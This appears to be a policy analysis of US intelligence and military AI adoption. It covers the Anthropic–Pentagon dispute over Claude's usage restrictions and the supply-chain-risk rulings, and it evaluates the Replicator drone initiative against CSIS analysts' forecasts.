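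The CIA has more than 300 AI projects, according to *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account by SCSP, which hosted Ellis's speech. That number doesn't show how many analysts use the tools or how much time they save.

The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes NSA software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can concentrate on the small share of intercepted messages that matter. It also reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. That is hard to reconcile with Ellis's assurance, unless other agencies are less strict than the CIA.

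In 2024 the agencies also gave public sources a more formal role by publishing their first joint strategy for open-source intelligence. CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* welcomed the strategy as an essential first step, though its public version was thin on detail. Harding returned to public information in *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a September 2025 commentary listed on CSIS's *Intelligence* page. By March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was drafting common rules to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

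### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the AI companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following timeline, based on the court's opinion.

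In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

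By then the military was relying on Claude in operations. Brookings' *Assessing the State of AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* notes that Claude was part of Maven and that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the military had used it through Palantir in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In both cases the model was inside another company's product. The Pentagon can therefore depend on a model and its supplier's terms even when it buys the product from someone else.

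Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company and called one of the designations "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on procurement security.

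The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In her view, it may not punish Anthropic by telling all federal agencies to cut ties or barring military contractors from unrelated business with the company. The appeals court upheld limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

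On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The designation under the 2018 law stands unless the court changes the ruling.

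### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that it shouldn't have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) treats this point as central to the ruling. A commander can't pause a mission to ask a company whether a use counts as autonomous warfare. It is also reasonable to want Congress and the courts, rather than a company's managers, to decide what the military may do.

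Anthropic's best argument is that a company can refuse to sell its product for some purposes, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The Pentagon had agreements with other AI companies, so it could have let the contract end. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that usually goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

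After Hegseth issued his ultimatum, the CSIS podcast episode *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* went through the arguments for each side. It also considered what might happen if he labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

Allen's earlier work helps explain why the Pentagon could lose suppliers. The executive who avoided military contracts was worried about profits and paperwork. A similar executive today would also have to consider that a disagreement over terms could end in a formal finding that the company is a security risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as such a risk. CCIA has an interest in narrow rules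 because its members may want government business, but the uncertainty is real while the courts disagree about how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

Critics such as Ayoub, who think military AI lacks oversight, might see Anthropic's limits as a useful check, since a contract term can at least stop some uses. The best reply is that such terms are a weak substitute for law, because Anthropic had already loosened its own for national security customers and another supplier may have none.

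Depending on a supplier can also be expensive, as the Army found with the license fees proposed for its XM-30 combat vehicle. US officials have voiced concern about relying on private AI companies that restrict how agencies use their products, according to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*.

The government could avoid a supplier's terms by building its own models, but it would need many of the people Allen says it can't hire or keep. A cheaper way to protect itself is to buy from several companies and keep the data, the tests and a few good engineers in-house. Switching suppliers would still take work. Task Force 59 could in principle try a different company's drones at its next exercise, 90 days later, but a headquarters that has built its daily work around Maven would first have to check that a replacement model finds the same targets.

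## What did CSIS analysts expect of Replicator, and what happened?

Replicator was the Pentagon's attempt to give its forces thousands of cheap drones within two years, largely by speeding up work already under way. Allen thought drones like these would need permanent programs. Shaan Shaikh, who studies missiles and drones at CSIS, thought the main job would be getting existing systems to work together. By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had apparently fielded hundreds of drones instead of thousands. It has since moved Replicator to a new group and asked Congress for far more money for drones.

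### How Replicator worked

Hicks, the former head of CSIS's International Security Program, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. She wanted "attritable" systems, meaning ones cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. The Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of them, in "multiple domains" such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months.

Replicator was a response to China, whose biggest advantage, Hicks said, was mass: "more ships, more missiles, more people" (The Japan Times, 2023). Cheap drones would spread American firepower over many more targets. They could also make defense expensive for China, which might have to fire missiles costing far more than the drones they destroyed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

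The fullest account of how the initiative worked is *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, who both helped create the initiative. They explain that the armed services nominated and bought the drones. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) coordinated the work. Each quarter, Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met the officials involved and removed obstacles.

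Most of Replicator's speed came from doing steps at the same time. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military service each check a requirement in turn, and choosing a product after that can take one to two years. For Replicator, the same people could join a secure call and settle the matter at once. Hicks approved the first group of drones in December 2023, less than four months after her announcement. The group included the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone made by AeroVironment. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors.

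Replicator had no budget line at first, because Hicks announced it after the Pentagon had sent Congress its fiscal year 2024 budget. In March 2024 she put the cost at about $1 billion over two years (Robertson 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). The Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $300 million from other accounts. Later that month Congress provided $200 million, far less than Hicks had predicted (Albon 2024, *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*). The $300 million and the $200 million probably overlap. Hicks and Sherman say that Congress paid for the new appropriation from the accounts named in the transfer request, and that the published figure was lower than the real one.

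The second year went worse. The Pentagon requested $500 million for fiscal year 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defense budget for that year and mostly froze spending at the old levels. A law signed on July 4, 2025, included a $500 million item that seems to match the request. If that was the second half of Replicator's money, it arrived eight weeks before the deadline.

The Pentagon had bought equipment quickly before. During the Iraq war, Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to the troops. A former manager of that program attributed its speed to support from the very top and an almost unlimited budget. Replicator had that support, but its budget was limited.

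### What CSIS analysts said

Allen discussed Replicator on September 13, 2023, in *AI and Autonomous-Powered U.S. Military*, an episode of the CSIS podcast The Truth of the Matter. The episode's description presents Replicator as a way to outcompete China's industrial advantages.

Allen was more specific in his Senate statement later that year, naming Replicator's drones as a good candidate for new programs of record. He wrote that AI projects outside such programs often struggle to keep going after development ends and to hand over what they have built to an organization that can maintain it.

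Setting up a new program of record usually takes years, so waiting for one would have used up most of Hicks's 24-month timetable. But if a service buys a drone without one, it may have no regular funding for training, repairs and spare parts. The problem is worse for attritable drones, because commanders expect to lose them and will keep needing more.

Allen's advice to set up programs to keep buying drones makes most sense as a second step, after the Pentagon has quickly bought the first ones. Hicks described a similar sequence in March 2024, when she said the services would make the larger investment once Replicator had lowered the barriers.

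In a discussion The Cipher Brief published soon after the announcement, Shaikh said the Pentagon could not move so fast on such a large effort without building on its past work on small drones. Hicks had called her speech "The Urgency to Innovate", and he suggested "The Urgency to Integrate" instead. He also asked whether the Pentagon would start production before finishing development, who would own the networks linking the drones, and how much each drone would cost.

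In the same discussion, Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University thought the technology was clearly ready and that bureaucracy would be the main cause of delay. He had co-written a piece for CSIS but appeared as an outside expert. Each added requirement, such as protection against electronic attack, would take more time, and drones that chose their own targets would need an extra policy review.

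### A test of Allen's advice

Allen returned to cheap autonomous aircraft in 2024 with CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, written with Isaac Goldston. These Air Force drones are much larger than most of Replicator's and will fly with crewed fighters. At CSIS's November 2024 event *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, Allen said the program had crossed the "valley of death" between prototype and real production and was now "a real program of record backed by real dollars". Goldston calculated in *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* that the program would spend more in its first two years than six earlier programs had spent in ten.

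The price also rose. One of those earlier programs had aimed for $3 million per aircraft, while the Air Force secretary estimated $25 million to $30 million for each new aircraft. A billion dollars would buy about 330 aircraft at the first price and at most 40 at the second. The new aircraft may well be better, but their price makes them harder to treat as expendable.

Allen and Goldston warned in their paper that managers would face constant temptation to accept slightly better performance for slightly more money and time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force CCA program still faces cost, bureaucratic hurdles despite positive movement*. So a program of record, the route Allen recommended for Replicator, can give a cheap drone steady funding but also make it more expensive.

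### What outside experts expected

Most outside experts also liked the goal. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) testified at a House hearing in October 2023 that the military needed the effort to escape a "death spiral" of rising costs and shrinking numbers of weapons (*Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, CNAS, 2023).

Clark and Patt, analysts at the Hudson Institute, agreed that building thousands of drones made sense. But they had studied earlier programs for uncrewed systems that the Pentagon cut back or canceled, and they blamed the cuts on overambitious goals and a lack of integration. They wanted Replicator to use existing technology on problems the military already had.

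Greenwalt (2023), in *DOD's Replicator Initiative*, was the most pessimistic about the schedule. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying that the acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting it, except in very limited cases outside the normal budgeting rules.

Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND told The Cipher Brief that building thousands of drones was not the most ambitious part of Replicator. The Pentagon also had to keep them cheap while making them useful in the Pacific, where they would have to cross long distances and rough seas and get past layered Chinese defenses. He thought it was even harder to work out how troops would use them alongside everything else.

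### Hundreds instead of thousands

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. It relies on one former official and links to an August 2025 discussion at Brookings. According to the Brookings transcript (2025), the speakers included T.S. Allen, a former Army officer who had worked on Replicator (not Gregory Allen of CSIS). Hicks and Sherman quote what seem to be the same remarks: when the official left in June, "hundreds" of systems had reached the troops and "thousands more" were on contract.

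That count is therefore from about two months before the deadline. It is also vague, since "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the Pentagon had delivered between a tenth and a little under half of that minimum.

The Washington Times (2025) reported in November that the Pentagon seemed to have fielded only hundreds of systems by the target date, although the exact number is secret. When the deadline passed, Pentagon spokespersons gave DefenseScoop (2025) no update. The Pentagon very likely missed its goal, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

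Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* cites some of the reasons reported by the Wall Street Journal. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or slow to build in the numbers needed. Some were unfinished or only concepts when officials picked them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. Asia Times adds that coordinating drones from different manufacturers was a particular problem.

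Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, also criticizes the price. It puts a Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000 and compares it with Ukrainian attack drones that can cost as little as $300, but the Switchblade flies much farther and carries a larger warhead. At $100,000 each, a billion dollars would still buy 10,000 drones, so price alone can't explain the shortfall. The late money and slow production probably mattered more.

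### Hicks's defense

Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left the Pentagon in January 2025. They don't know whether it met the deadline, but they suggest it may have reached its goal since. They add that their plan had assumed a roughly normal budget process, but Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed one for 2025.

They also argue that Replicator was "never just about buying drones". They wanted a faster method that the Pentagon could reuse, and they see signs that it caught on. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the July 2025 law put another $4 billion to $8 billion into the kinds of systems chosen for Replicator.

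Hicks is defending her own project, and it is easier to claim success at a broad aim such as changing the culture than at delivering a set number of drones by a set date, a target she chose herself. The extra money is better evidence, because a different administration and Congress provided it, but it doesn't prove that Replicator was the cause. The war in Ukraine was also showing the value of cheap drones, and the Pentagon might have bought more of them anyway.

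William Hartung of the Quincy Institute called the delays "totally predictable". He thinks it matters more whether the Pentagon can test new technology properly before buying it in bulk. Officials reportedly picked some systems that were still concepts, which supports his worry.

Secrecy makes Replicator harder to judge. Hicks and Sherman say they withheld details so that China wouldn't learn them, which is a sensible reason to hide what a drone can do. They concede that disclosing the total cost earlier might have prevented some criticism. Members of Congress also complained about trouble getting information, even though they had to approve the money.

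### Who runs it now

The Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times that, after the deadline, it moved the Replicator portfolio from the DIU to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin started a second phase, Replicator 2, in September 2024 to protect bases from small drones. In August 2025 Hegseth gave its resources to a counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, which announced the first purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's order. The first phase had delivered its first drones in about nine months.

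The Pentagon now plans to spend much more on drones. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. Of that, $16.9 billion is for buying unmanned systems, almost 17 times what Hicks planned to spend on Replicator's first phase. The request covers far more than the DAWG, so it doesn't show how much the group would receive.

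Some of the new drones are also much cheaper. The Army plans to buy about 340,000 small ones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. These are for combat units, and not all of them would suit a war across the Pacific.

Responsibility for Replicator's drones may soon change again. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy and use drones (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The DIU's director is one of two people preparing it. The Pentagon hopes to establish the command by October 2027 but needs Congress to pass legislation first. If the command takes over the DAWG's work, it will be the third organization to manage Replicator's drones in about four years.

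### How well did the CSIS analysts do?

Shaikh was right that Replicator would have to build on existing work. Most of the drones the Pentagon has publicly named were established products, and the reported trouble with unfinished systems suggests that the Pentagon should have relied more on existing work.

Shaikh was also right to stress integration. Software for controlling mixed groups of drones became one of the main reported failures, and experts were still raising integration problems two years in, according to Shephard Media's *What's next for the Pentagon after the Replicator programme?*. But he had presented integration more as an opportunity than as a likely point of failure, so Clark and Patt deserve more credit for the warning.

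Shaikh was too hopeful about how open the Pentagon would be. He expected answers to his questions soon if the timetable was accurate, but the Pentagon still keeps many of the details secret. He also argued that short-range drones could help defend Taiwan if the military placed them nearby, which he thought would be politically difficult before a war and logistically difficult during one. Nobody can yet tell whether he was right about this, and in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed range as an open question.

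Kallenborn's forecast was about half right, though it doesn't count for or against CSIS. The schedule slipped, and the late budgets fit his complaint about bureaucracy. He was too confident about the technology, at least about the software that had to coordinate the drones.

Allen's point about programs of record has held up less clearly. In August 2024 Hicks said people had stopped asking "Can it work?" and started asking "Will it stick?", according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. So far it mostly has. The work survived a change of administration, and Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that the next budget would pay for thousands more systems. This may be partly because Hicks left the buying to the services, so Replicator was never as far outside the normal acquisition system as its publicity implied.

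But the repeated changes of management fit Allen's warning about handing projects over. Some of the new money may also not last. Hegseth wants about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems on top of the regular 2027 budget, and he describes the money as a one-time investment. It could pay for many drones, but the services would still need regular budgets to replace the ones they lose.
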